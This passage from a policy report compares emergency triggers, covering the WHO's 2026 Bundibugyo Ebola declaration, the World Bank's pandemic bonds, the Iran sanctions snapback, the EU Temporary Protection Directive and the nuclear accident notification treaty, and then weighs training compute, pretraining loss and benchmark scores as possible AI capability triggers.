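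That distinction seems right, and it shows that the WHO's main indicator was expected growth rather than deaths so far. Craig and colleagues also think politics played a part, because the memory of 2014 gives the WHO a strong incentive to act early on Ebola. They infer these reasons from the features of the two outbreaks, so they can't show how much weight the WHO gave each reason.

### The outbreak after the declaration

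Uganda quickly brought its outbreak under control, with 20 confirmed cases, two deaths and no new cases detected after 16 July. The WHO and Africa CDC recognised the end of the outbreak on 27 August (Xinhua, *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting*, 2026).

In Congo the outbreak kept growing:

| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases in Congo | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May | 8 | 4 |
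| 26 August | 5,794 | 2,786 |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 5,678 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 |

The August figures come from WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and the last two rows come from later bulletins in the same series. Confirmed cases rose by about 70 a day between late August and mid-November, and by about 62 a day over the next two weeks. The epidemic therefore seems to have stopped accelerating, unless laboratories and surveillance teams have reached the limit of what they can detect. About 35 people a day were dying in late November. If that continued, deaths would pass the West African epidemic's total of 11,300 around the end of April 2027.

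Poor detection may well help explain why the Ebola outbreak in Congo remained out of control. Africa CDC estimated that surveillance had missed 80 per cent of new patients until they turned up as cases, according to ABC News' *Ebola outbreak remains out of control in Congo 6 months into response* (2026). Response teams were following up 79 to 84 per cent of listed contacts each week, but this is reassuring only if the lists include most people at risk. Of the 720 deaths reported in the three weeks to 17 November, 452 occurred outside treatment centres, where patients are more likely to infect their families.

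By September the United States had reported $887 million in Ebola-related aid, and a fundraising drive that month raised nearly $3 billion in pledges. Olayinka Ilesanmi, an epidemiologist who worked on the West African epidemic, argues in allAfrica's *Delayed International Support Has Hampered Efforts to Contain and Treat Ebola* (2026) that much of this help came too late. The WHO's emergency fund had provided $3.9 million by 20 May. The WHO said that large cuts in international aid over the previous year had also slowed the response.

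Money also failed to reach the people doing the work. *DRC's Ebola Outbreak* (Cullinan, 2026) describes an international response that began quickly but was so poorly tracked that after four months nobody could say how many agencies were involved. In October, Africa CDC raised concerns about more than $700 million in unaccounted-for aid. Health workers went on strike over pay that was months overdue, and some confirmed patients went without treatment.

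Even a well-run response would have struggled with the fighting. In early November armed men attacked the town of Cantine-Aloya, killed 66 people and burned down three health facilities. Three Ebola patients and about 1,000 contacts fled, according to *Six Months Into Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak, Conflict Is Biggest Obstacle To Response* (Cullinan, 2026). Each contact who disappears may start a new chain of infection that responders won't find until someone is seriously ill.

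On 18 November the Director-General, again following the committee's advice, kept the emergency in force.

### Did states follow the travel advice?

Some governments ignored the WHO's advice not to restrict travel. A US entry ban took effect the day after the declaration. According to the CDC's *What Travelers Need to Know About Returning to the United States* (2026), it covered certain non-citizens who had been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days. Jordan and Bahrain suspended entry on 19 May, and Canada and the Bahamas announced bans a week later. A Reuters list published in the Sunday Times' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) has other examples, from airport screening to a 21-day quarantine in Thailand.

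Others did as the WHO advised. The European Union's health security committee decided that even entry screening was unnecessary. But bans elsewhere affected European airlines too. KLM cancelled flights to Uganda because some countries' rules applied to its crews.

The list covers only governments that took measures, so it can't give a compliance rate. *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (Rhymer and Speare, 2017) gives one for the West African epidemic. Of the 187 countries it had information on, nearly a third had gone beyond the WHO's advice, most of them by refusing entry to foreigners who had recently been in an affected country. Compliance was much worse in the COVID-19 pandemic, when almost every country restricted travel in some way, although the WHO had advised against it at the start.

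Unclear wording may explain some of the disobedience. Worsnop and colleagues, whose work Hemmat et al. summarise, found that recommendations on travel and trade were often hard to interpret and to relate to states' legal obligations. In May 2026, the first advice was that no country should restrict travel. Within five days, the formal recommendations in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) said only that suspending flights and refusing entry were not recommended "at the time". A government could read this as leaving the matter open.

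Governments' interests probably explain travel bans more than wording does. A ban does almost no harm to a country with few travellers from Congo, and most of the damage falls on Congo, Uganda and the outbreak response. Such a country's government can therefore rationally impose a ban even if it expects little benefit. Voters may also punish a government for an imported case but are unlikely to punish it for a delayed shipment of protective equipment in Ituri.

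The WHO's claim that restrictions have "no basis in science" also goes further than the evidence from this outbreak supports. In October two travellers who had been in Congo passed through Uganda and tested positive in Kenya and Nigeria. An entry ban might have stopped them, while a temperature check can miss someone who is infected but not yet ill. The WHO also worries that bans push people towards unmonitored crossings. By November, screening on informal routes inside Congo had found 71 people with Ebola, so infected people do use such routes, but this doesn't show that foreign bans drove them there.

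Uganda called air travel restrictions against it "unfair", according to The Standard's *Uganda slams unfair Ebola air travel restrictions* (2026). But it had closed its own border with Congo, and Tedros asked it to reconsider, according to The Jerusalem Post. In October, after the cases in Kenya and Nigeria, Uganda also barred people who had been in Congo from transiting through its territory.

### Does fear of restrictions discourage reporting?

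Other countries can impose bans within days of a government reporting an outbreak, while help may take months to arrive. This gives the government more reason to delay reporting and hope that the outbreak dies out. If it delays, the rest of the world loses the period when the outbreak is easiest to stop.

There is some evidence that governments hide outbreaks, as China did with SARS, and that others suffer for being open. When South Africa reported the omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, dozens of countries banned travel from southern Africa within days, and South African officials complained they were being punished for good science. In June 2026 Tedros said countries should reconsider their restrictions on Uganda because it was reporting openly (allAfrica, *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda*, 2026). Congo's health minister called the bans discriminatory, and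 his government had to negotiate with Washington for an early end to the American ban (The Washington Times, 2026).

The WHO's own officials hesitated to declare an emergency in 2014, partly because they feared that a declaration would harm the affected economies. If a trigger depends on a state's report and then on an official's declaration, the same fear can therefore cause it to fail at either step.

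One reply is that staying silent no longer protects a country much. Foreign laboratories, aid groups and journalists often find out about an outbreak anyway, and a government caught hiding one may face harsher bans for longer. A country can also lose travel links because of its location, whether or not it has an outbreak to report. The 2026 bans covered South Sudan, although on 22 May the WHO listed only Congo and Uganda as having detected the virus.

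States also kept reporting cases in 2026 after seeing other countries face bans. Kenya and Nigeria both announced imported cases in October, about five months after the first bans on Uganda, and presumably knew they risked the same. But their cases involved international travellers and would have been difficult to hide, so they are weaker evidence of whether a government would report a cluster of unexplained deaths in a remote province.

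A further objection is that fear is often not the main cause of delay. The 2026 outbreak went unrecognised for its first weeks because clinicians didn't suspect Ebola and the local test couldn't detect this species. Once the national laboratory had identified the virus, both governments announced it on the same day. Better laboratories would have helped more in this case than a promise of open borders.

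Governments clearly have an incentive to delay reporting outbreaks, and fear of the consequences plausibly does delay some reports, but the record since 2009 doesn't show how often. Researchers can count the outbreaks that governments report late, but not the ones they hide successfully, and a late report could as easily result from poor laboratories as from a decision to wait.

The effect of a declaration is also hard to separate from the effect of the outbreak. The American ban took effect one day after the declaration, but also three days after Congo and Uganda confirmed the virus. Governments might have imposed the same bans without a declaration.

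### Did declarations improve outcomes?

How quickly the WHO declared each of the three Ebola emergencies explains little by itself about the number of cases. The WHO took over four months to declare the West African emergency, and the epidemic reached 28,600 cases. It took nearly a year in eastern Congo, where the outbreak ended with about 3,500 cases, over 70 per cent of them before the declaration. In 2026 it took 12 days, and there have been over 12,500 cases so far.

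The 2018 outbreak was smaller despite the longest wait for a declaration. Responders had an effective vaccine against that species of the virus and gave it to hundreds of thousands of people. Responders in West Africa had no such vaccine in 2014, and no approved vaccine or treatment exists for Bundibugyo. A declaration can speed up research, but it can't supply a vaccine or treatment that is still being developed. By November 2026, two more candidate vaccines were due to join a trial.

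Uganda and Congo offer a closer comparison, since both faced the same virus under the same declaration. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) praised Uganda's rapid control of the outbreak and expressed "grave concern" about Congo. Uganda had an easier task because almost all of its early patients had come from Congo, its health workers were looking for them, and it wasn't fighting a war in the affected area. But it also made difficult decisions quickly, such as postponing a pilgrimage that can draw two million people.

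The declaration may still have helped in both countries. It gave Uganda's government grounds for cancelling a major event when the country had only two confirmed cases, and it gave donors a reason to pay attention to Ituri. Without it, the epidemic in Congo might have been larger. But no study has measured that effect, and it would be difficult to estimate reliably because there have been only nine declarations, for very different diseases.

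Better evidence may be coming. In its recommendations of May 2026, the WHO asked all states to report to it every quarter, on a standard form, how far they have carried out the recommendations. If the WHO published these reports by country, researchers could at least check whether the states that followed the advice detected cases sooner and had fewer of them.

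## What do triggers in pandemic insurance, sanctions, refugee law and nuclear accidents add?

The IEA and WHO triggers differ in too many ways to tell easily which feature produced which result. Four other triggers are easier to learn from because each takes one design choice nearly to its extreme. The World Bank's pandemic bonds paid out by a strict formula. A single government could bring back UN sanctions on Iran. The European Union's scheme for mass arrivals of refugees starts only after a vote. The treaty on nuclear accidents depends on a country reporting its own accident.

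### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

After donors were slow to fund the response to Ebola in West Africa in 2014, the World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) so that money would be ready the next time. Most of that money came from a form of insurance. In 2017 investors bought high-interest three-year bonds, agreeing to lose some or all of their money if a qualifying epidemic broke out. The money they lost would go to the world's poorest countries as grants.

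The World Bank (2017) sold $320 million of these bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through similar contracts called swaps. Class A bonds covered pandemic flu and coronaviruses, while class B covered coronaviruses, Ebola and several rarer diseases. Class B investors took more risk, so their bonds paid 11.1 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, compared with 6.5 for class A.

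People who stand to lose their money this way want a trigger that no official can bend. World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the start of the outbreak.
- The running total of cases had reached 250.
- At least 250 people had died in countries belonging to the World Bank's lending arms.
- More than one country had at least 20 deaths.
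- Laboratories had confirmed more than 20 per cent of the cases.
- The number of cases was growing exponentially.

All of these conditions had to hold at once. A private risk-modelling firm, AIR Worldwide, did the calculation from the WHO's published figures. Neither the WHO nor the World Bank had to decide whether there was an emergency, and the affected countries didn't have to ask for anything.

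### Why the bonds paid nothing for Ebola in Congo

For Ebola, the bonds would pay $45 million after 250 confirmed deaths, provided that at least 20 people had also died in a second country. The outbreak in eastern Congo passed 250 deaths by December 2018, according to the insurance trade site Artemis. But only four people died in Uganda, all from a family that had crossed the border to get treatment, so the bonds paid nothing.

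Michael Bennett, who ran the World Bank's derivatives business, told the Reuters journalist Strohecker that the bonds covered cross-border events. That was true, and the Bank had mentioned borders when it launched them. Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan (2025) argue in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* that critics should have criticized the choice of events to cover, since the formula did what its designers intended.

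This is a fair defence of the formula but a weak defence of the facility. The World Bank wanted to stop outbreaks before they became pandemics, and the best time to do that is before the disease has killed 20 people in a second country. The condition also had the perverse effect of denying Congo insurance money if health workers at the Ugandan border stopped the disease from spreading into Uganda.

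Besides its insurance, the PEF had a smaller pot of donors' money, the "cash window", which its steering body could spend at its discretion even when the formula's conditions weren't met. The cash window paid $11.4 million for an earlier Congolese Ebola outbreak in 2018 and $50 million for the large one in 2019. The 2019 payment was slightly more than the formula would have paid at 250 deaths.

### What the bonds paid for COVID-19

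The bonds did pay for COVID-19, but late. For their purposes the outbreak began on 31 December 2019, when China informed the WHO.

| Date in 2020 | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 January | The WHO declares an emergency |
| 24 March | The 12-week waiting period ends |
| 31 March | The first week in which the growth condition holds begins |
| 13 April | The second week of data needed to check growth ends |
| 16–17 April | AIR reports that all the conditions hold |
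| 27 April | The steering body divides the money among 64 countries |
| 30 September | The last of the money reaches them |

AIR's report came 108 days after the outbreak began and 78 days after the WHO's declaration. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) cites a calculation that the bonds could not have paid before 9 April. Nearly all of the delay therefore came from the rule's design rather than from slow work.

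The waiting period was there because early case counts fluctuate a lot, and 12 weeks of data give a steadier picture. But an epidemic gets more expensive to control during the wait. Tacheva and colleagues repeat a WHO estimate that an effective response to Ebola in 2014 would have cost $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that. Even if those figures are far off, a payment in the fourth month buys much less than the same payment in the first.

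The growth condition caused most of the trouble. Meenan points out in *The future of pandemic financing* that the bonds might easily not have paid at all in the worst pandemic for a century if the WHO's count of new cases had followed a slightly different path. Meenan suspects that the designers added the condition partly to save money, because each extra condition makes a payment less likely and the insurance cheaper. But when a formula requires every condition to be met at once, each extra condition also makes missed alarms more likely.

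A condition based on confirmed cases partly measures how good a country's laboratories are. The World Bank notes that the poorest countries had only 4,653 known cases when the bonds paid, or 0.62 per cent of the world's total, and on that measure the money came early. But those cases were spread over 59 countries, as Meenan says, and most had little capacity for testing. Madhav and colleagues call it a "cruel irony" that laboratories are weakest in the places that most need the money.

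The facility paid out $195.84 million of its $425 million in cover. For a coronavirus, it could pay all of class B, which was $150 million including the swaps, but only a sixth of class A's $275 million. The payout averaged about $3 million for each of the 64 countries that shared it.

### Was the insurance a bad deal?

By mid-2019 the World Bank's pandemic financing scheme had many critics. LSE's *World Bank pandemic financing scheme serves private sector interests* (2019) summarises a study by Bangin Brim and Clare Wenham, who applied the scheme's trigger rules to past outbreaks and found that only two since 2006 would have met them, Rift Valley fever in 2006 and Ebola in West Africa. By 2019 investors had received $114.5 million and countries had received $51.4 million, all of it from the scheme's cash window. Lawrence Summers, once the World Bank's chief economist, called the scheme "an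 embarrassing mistake".

COVID-19 reversed those sums within a year. The insurance paid out nearly twice the $107.2 million that donors had paid in premiums. Neither result proves much about the price, since any insurance looks like poor value until a disaster makes it pay out. Brim and Wenham's test on past outbreaks is better evidence, because it covers more than one event. The trigger would have fired twice in about 13 years, so it was bound to miss many outbreaks that needed money quickly.

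The World Bank didn't renew the insurance when the bonds matured in July 2020, and it closed the facility in April 2021. Madhav and colleagues say a good trigger should be simple, transparent, objective, verifiable and agreed in advance. They think the PEF fell short mainly on simplicity, transparency and ease of verification. Outsiders couldn't quickly repeat the growth calculation because its method and data were hard to get, and a formula loses much of its advantage if only one firm can work out the answer.

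### Money that follows a declaration

The Pandemic Fund, a newer facility hosted by the World Bank, uses a human decision where the PEF used a formula. Its *Emergency Financing Procedures* (2025) make a WHO emergency declaration the main prompt for the Fund's board to consider releasing money. Staff write a note on the outbreak within five days, and the board meets within three weeks. The board decides by consensus and can postpone the decision to another meeting, so no money is released unless it agrees.

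The Fund first used a WHO declaration in this way under the new procedures in 2026. On 29 May, 12 days after the WHO declared the Ebola emergency, the board activated up to $220.6 million (The Pandemic Fund's *Statement from the Voting Members of the Governing Board* (2026)). This was far quicker than the PEF. But $175.7 million of this was already committed to projects in nine countries, which could now ask to spend it on Ebola instead. The remaining $44.9 million came from faster approval of projects that countries were already preparing. The 12 days also don't include the time needed for money to reach clinics. After the board's decision, the procedures allow a week to meet the countries, two weeks for their requests and up to about two weeks for a reply.

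Madhav and colleagues warn that tying a payment to an emergency declaration may make officials more or less willing to declare one, especially if their own organisation would receive some of the money. The WHO often takes part in responses funded by such payments. Having a board decide separately whether to release the money reduces this pressure but makes the money less predictable.

### The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran

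In July 2015 Iran agreed with six other countries to limit its nuclear programme under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. In return, the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran. The Western governments worried that if Iran broke its promises, they would need a new Council resolution to restore the sanctions, and Russia or China could veto it.

Resolution 2231 got round this by changing what the Council would vote on. Under paragraph 11, quoted on the website of the standard handbook The Procedure of the UN Security Council, any state taking part in the deal can notify the Council of something that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the commitments. The Council must then vote within 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody has proposed one after ten days, the Council's president must do so. If the Council doesn't adopt it, the old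 sanctions return.

A Security Council resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from a permanent member. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* explains that France or Britain could notify the Council and then, if necessary, veto a resolution to keep sanctions lifted. One government could therefore restore sanctions even if the other fourteen members objected. At the IEA, by contrast, at least 23 countries must agree to stop the group's emergency measures.

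Under the paragraph, only the complaining state has to believe that there has been a breach. Its accusation counts as the finding, and no inspector or court has to confirm it. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2025) reported that the sanctions returned after a determination that Iran had failed to perform its obligations, but the Council never voted on whether Iran had failed to do so.

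This made the deal possible, because governments that couldn't be sure of getting the sanctions back would have had much more reason to refuse to lift them. Iran accepted a trigger its opponents controlled because doing so brought sanctions relief years earlier than it would otherwise have come.

### The failed attempt of 2020

The United States left the deal in May 2018, and in August 2020 it tried to use the snapback anyway. It argued that the resolution had named it as a participant, and that leaving a non-binding political arrangement couldn't take away a right granted by a binding resolution. In its letter to the Council (United Nations (2020)), it called this a "fixed right".

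Most of the other members, including America's European allies, replied that a country that had left the deal was no longer a participant. The Council's president didn't put a resolution to a vote. A month later, the United States announced that the sanctions were back, but hardly any other government agreed, and the UN didn't restore them.

The snapback formally needs no one's consent, but in practice other governments have to accept that the state triggering it is entitled to do so. The resolution named no body to decide whether it is.

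### August and September 2025

France, Germany and Britain (the E3), which were still in the deal, notified the Council on 28 August 2025 that Iran was in significant non-performance (United Nations (2025)). South Korea held the Council presidency in September and tabled the required draft. Under its single operative paragraph, the old sanctions resolutions would "remain terminated", according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025).

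Only four Council members supported the draft in the vote on 19 September, so it would have failed even if permanent members had no veto. A week later Russia and China proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months, until 18 April 2026, to give diplomacy more time (Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025)). The Council rejected that too, and the sanctions returned at the end of the 30 days, on 27 September in New York and 28 September in Europe.

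The mechanism took 30 days once someone used it, but the E3 used it more than five and a half years after opening a formal dispute with Iran in January 2020. A deadline seems to have forced the decision. Resolution 2231 was due to end on 18 October 2025, and the right to restore the sanctions would have ended with it. The E3 acted 51 days before that date.

It was reasonable for the E3 to hold back. The snapback restored all the old sanctions at once, so it offered no milder response to a smaller breach. A government could also use it only once. Iran had a reason to negotiate until the E3 used it, and afterwards the E3 had no similar threat to make. Any government holding a trigger this severe will be tempted to save it, which makes missed alarms more likely, even though no one can block its use.

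### Was the snapback valid?

Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argues that the E3's notification had no legal effect because the E3 went straight to the Council without using the deal's procedure for settling disputes. The E3 reply that they started that procedure on 14 January 2020 and that the deal's coordinator confirmed it at the time.

The E3 have the stronger argument on the text. Paragraph 11 requires a notification from a participant that believes there has been a serious breach, and the E3 were participants who said they believed this. Whether they had also exhausted the deal's procedure is less clear, because a dispute that had been open for more than five years could count as either thoroughly explored or long abandoned. But the American case in 2020 also rested on a close reading of the text, and it failed. The larger difference was political, since this time most of the Council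 supported those invoking the rule.

Iran also cites the votes of 19 and 26 September as proof that the members disagreed about whether the notification was valid. They did disagree, but the mechanism was designed to work despite disagreement. It would have had no purpose if sanctions returned only when everyone agreed.

By December 2025 the two sides were acting on opposing views of whether the UN sanctions on Iran were in force. Security Council Report (2025), a research organisation that follows the Council, describes Russia, China and Iran as holding that Resolution 2231 had expired in full. The E3 and their supporters held that all the earlier sanctions had been restored, along with the committee and panel of experts that used to oversee them. Both sides include permanent members with vetoes, so the Council can't easily settle the dispute.

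That weakens the sanctions in practice, because they depend on governments to enforce them, and two of the most important, Russia and China, regard them as void. The reversed veto could stop the two countries from blocking the sanctions' return, but it couldn't make them enforce the sanctions.

The snapback is also hard to reverse, because lifting the sanctions again would need an ordinary resolution, which France, Britain or the United States could veto. Iran therefore has no quick remedy if the E3's notification was mistaken.

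### Temporary protection in the European Union

The wars in the former Yugoslavia sent large numbers of refugees into western Europe in the 1990s, and governments struggled to handle so many individual asylum claims. The Council of the European Union responded with *Council Directive 2001/55/EC* (2001), usually called the Temporary Protection Directive. Once it applies, it gives a whole group of people residence permits, access to work and other help without requiring each person to prove an asylum claim.

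The directive's indicator is a "mass influx" of displaced people from a particular country or region. It requires a large number of arrivals but doesn't say how large. The European Commission makes a proposal, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, decides by qualified majority whether there is a mass influx. A qualified majority now means at least 55 per cent of the member states with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Protection then begins immediately, according to a European Parliament summary.

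The Council therefore decides whether there is a mass influx and whether to act in a single vote, whereas the IEA keeps the two decisions separate. A minister on the Council who doesn't want to give protection has to vote that there is no mass influx, however many people have arrived.

In 2015 more than a million people reached Europe by sea, many of them Syrians fleeing civil war. The Council never activated the directive in response, although this was the largest movement of refugees into the EU since the directive's adoption and would seem to meet any plausible definition of a "large number".

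The record doesn't show clearly why nobody proposed a vote. The Refugee Law Reader, a teaching guide, lists governments' fear that temporary protection would be a "pull factor" that encouraged more people to come. The arrivals also came from several countries, including Afghanistan and Iraq, so a rule about one country or region fitted them less well. They were distributed very unevenly, and one of the directive's aims is to balance the effort between member states. Governments that had received few asylum seekers could therefore expect to take more if the directive applied, which gave them a good reason not to want a vote.

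Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The Commission proposed a decision declaring a mass influx, which would trigger temporary protection (EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)91* (2022)). The Council adopted it on 4 March, eight days after the invasion (Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/382* (2022)). This was the first use of the directive in more than twenty years.

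The rule hadn't changed, so the difference must come from what governments wanted. They had strong political reasons to support Ukraine. Many Ukrainians could already enter the EU without a visa, so refusing protection would have kept few of them out, which made the pull factor argument much weaker. Ukraine's neighbours were receiving most of the refugees and wanted them to be able to move on.

The directive still helped, because governments had settled in 2001 what rights people would get and the Council only had to decide who would get them. Even with goodwill, writing those rules from scratch for 27 countries would almost certainly have taken longer than eight days.

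Its rule for ending the emergency has been less firm. Protection lasts for one year, continues automatically for up to two periods of six months, and can then run for up to another year if the Council agrees. On a plain reading, the maximum is three years, which would have ended in March 2025, but the Council has extended protection for Ukrainians to March 2027. If governments can agree to exceed a maximum period, it only means they must vote again to continue, though few people would want to send Ukrainians home during a war.

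### The duty to report a nuclear accident

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. On 26 September, governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). It came into force on 27 October, and 136 states and organisations now belong to it, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

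The consequences are light. A country that has a qualifying accident only has to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the states the accident may affect, and give them what information it has. It must do this "forthwith", which sets no specific deadline, while the WHO's rules set a deadline of 24 hours.

Article 1 covers an accident from which a release of radioactive material "occurs or is likely to occur", if the accident has caused or may cause a release across a border that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". An accident can therefore meet the threshold before the release has happened, crossed a border or harmed anyone. But "significance" has no number attached to it, so an official can justify reporting almost any leak, or decline to report one by saying that it was too small to matter abroad.

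The country with the accident makes that judgement itself. If states disagree, the treaty allows for arbitration or a case before the International Court of Justice, but states can opt out of both. Uzbekistan, which joined in 2025, made a declaration under this opt-out clause (Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*).

There seems to be no systematic public record of how well states have complied, and the best-known cases are hard to interpret. Japan informed the IAEA about the Fukushima accident on its first day, in March 2011, but could hardly have hidden an accident that followed one of the largest earthquakes ever recorded.

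In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that doesn't occur naturally. No government reported an accident. Scientists traced the release to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, but Russia denied that there had been an accident there.

If the scientists were right, a country failed to report a release that reached much of the continent. Yet it may not have broken the treaty, because the levels measured elsewhere in Europe were too low to endanger anyone's health. Other countries would still have wanted to know what had happened, whether it was over and how close they had come to something worse. A threshold based on harm abroad doesn't cover near misses like this, even though countries could learn a lot from them.

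One advantage of radioactivity as an indicator is that neighbouring countries can measure it themselves. Sweden detected Chernobyl without Soviet help, and in 2017 monitoring stations narrowed the source of a radioactive release to one region without a notification. A government deciding whether to conceal an accident therefore has to consider that other countries may detect it. If they have no instruments of their own, they mostly have to rely on what the reporting country tells them, even when it has a duty to notify.

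### The four triggers compared

Surprisingly, the trigger that needed a vote was the fastest, at eight days, while the one that left nothing to human judgement took more than three months. Governments can vote quickly when they already agree, but a formula can't trigger until its waiting periods have passed. However, the eight-day vote was in 2022, and in 2015 the same trigger was never put to a vote.

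| | Pandemic bonds | Iran snapback | Temporary Protection Directive | Early Notification Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Cases, deaths, spread and growth, with fixed figures | "Significant non-performance" of the nuclear deal | A "mass influx" of displaced people, with no figure | A release that could matter for safety in another state, with no figure |
| Finder | A private firm, using WHO data | Any state taking part in the deal | EU ministers, by qualified majority | The country that had the accident |
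| Default | No payment unless every condition holds | Sanctions return unless the Council votes to keep them lifted | No group protection without a vote | Other states hear nothing officially |
| Speed | 108 days from the first COVID-19 alert to the trigger, nine months to the last payment | 30 days from notification, after more than five years of dispute | 8 days in 2022 | "Forthwith", with no deadline |
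| Result | Nothing for Ebola in Congo, $195.84 million for COVID-19 | UN sanctions restored in 2025, but Russia and China reject them | Unused in 2015, used for Ukrainians since 2022 | Near-universal silence over the 2017 release, and no systematic record of compliance |

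## Could a measure of AI capability serve as a trigger?

A capability trigger would depend on what an AI system can do, whether or not it has harmed anyone. It could let governments act before any damage occurs, as the Bangladesh Red Crescent does when a flood forecast crosses a set level. Choosing the indicator is hard. Ideally, it would rise with the danger, outsiders could measure it, companies couldn't manipulate it, and it would keep its meaning as the technology changed. No measure now in use meets all four criteria. The best option is probably to select models for testing using a cheap measure with a low threshold, and to base the trigger itself on a test of one specific dangerous ability.

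### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) as posing systemic risk, which gives their developers extra duties. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, has a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and counts later training as well as the original run. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed treaty proposals with thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25.

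Compute is popular with regulators because it is a physical resource. Large training runs need huge numbers of advanced chips, which come from a few suppliers and are much easier to find than a clever algorithm. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable, but this is only an observed pattern, and capability is only a rough guide to danger.

The strongest evidence against compute thresholds comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training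 that teaches models to solve problems, so it doesn't leave out a large part of the total.

A reply to that post points out that because it says only "most," Anthropic's strongest models could have used more. SB 53 may well still cover the company, since a single model above the threshold makes its developer subject to the law. But a trigger set at 10^26 and applied to each model separately would have missed most of a leading company's models that year.

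Lowering the threshold helps only for a while, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three, the last of which is well below the EU's threshold. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal to revise compute thresholds as often as every couple of months, whereas the oil treaty's 7 per cent threshold has not changed since 1974.

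Outsiders also measure compute less accurately than one might expect. Kaplan says public estimates of the compute used for Claude models have typically been too high. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but they need the company's records to know which model the chips were training.

Compute used after training also affects what a model can do. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models keep improving as users give them more compute per task, even beyond the most they used per task in training. A harmless model could therefore become dangerous when given enough compute per task, with no change in its training compute.

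These faults matter less if crossing the threshold only means that someone tests the model. A false alarm then leads only to an unnecessary test. The WHO's rules for reporting outbreaks have a low threshold for much the same reason.

### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another measure that comes from training, pretraining loss (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). It measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before the model goes through reinforcement learning. Developers would compare their models' loss and agree on a level that none of them would go below until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. This would effectively be a trigger, with an indicator, a threshold and a condition for lifting the restriction.

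Loss avoids the main problem with compute because it falls when algorithms improve as well as when developers use more chips. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

But it would have missed most of the progress before that. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's data showed little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, mainly because of training after the stage that loss measures. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to Pachocki, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit.

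Companies' loss figures also aren't comparable yet. Models predict text in small pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their average losses per token are 0.77 and 0.59. The second looks much closer to a limit, although neither predicts better. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would fix this, as long as nobody trained on it.

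Deciding where to put the threshold is harder. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's figure falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. A government could enforce a limit at 0.70, but would struggle to explain what danger the limit was meant to prevent.

### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems used to score AI models. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, shows how quickly a benchmark threshold could become outdated. The best model scored about 5 per cent when the tier launched in July 2025. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

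If governments had agreed in July 2025 to trigger emergency measures at 50 per cent, the threshold would have looked distant, but models would have crossed it within 14 months, perhaps before the agreement came into force. There would also have been no room for a second, higher level, like the oil treaty's 12 per cent, because the models' nearly perfect score could hardly rise further.

A score of 50 per cent on a mathematics test doesn't correspond to any particular danger. Negotiators would probably have chosen it because it was a round number that no model had reached. This is a bigger problem than saturation, which alone wouldn't ruin a trigger that had to work only once.

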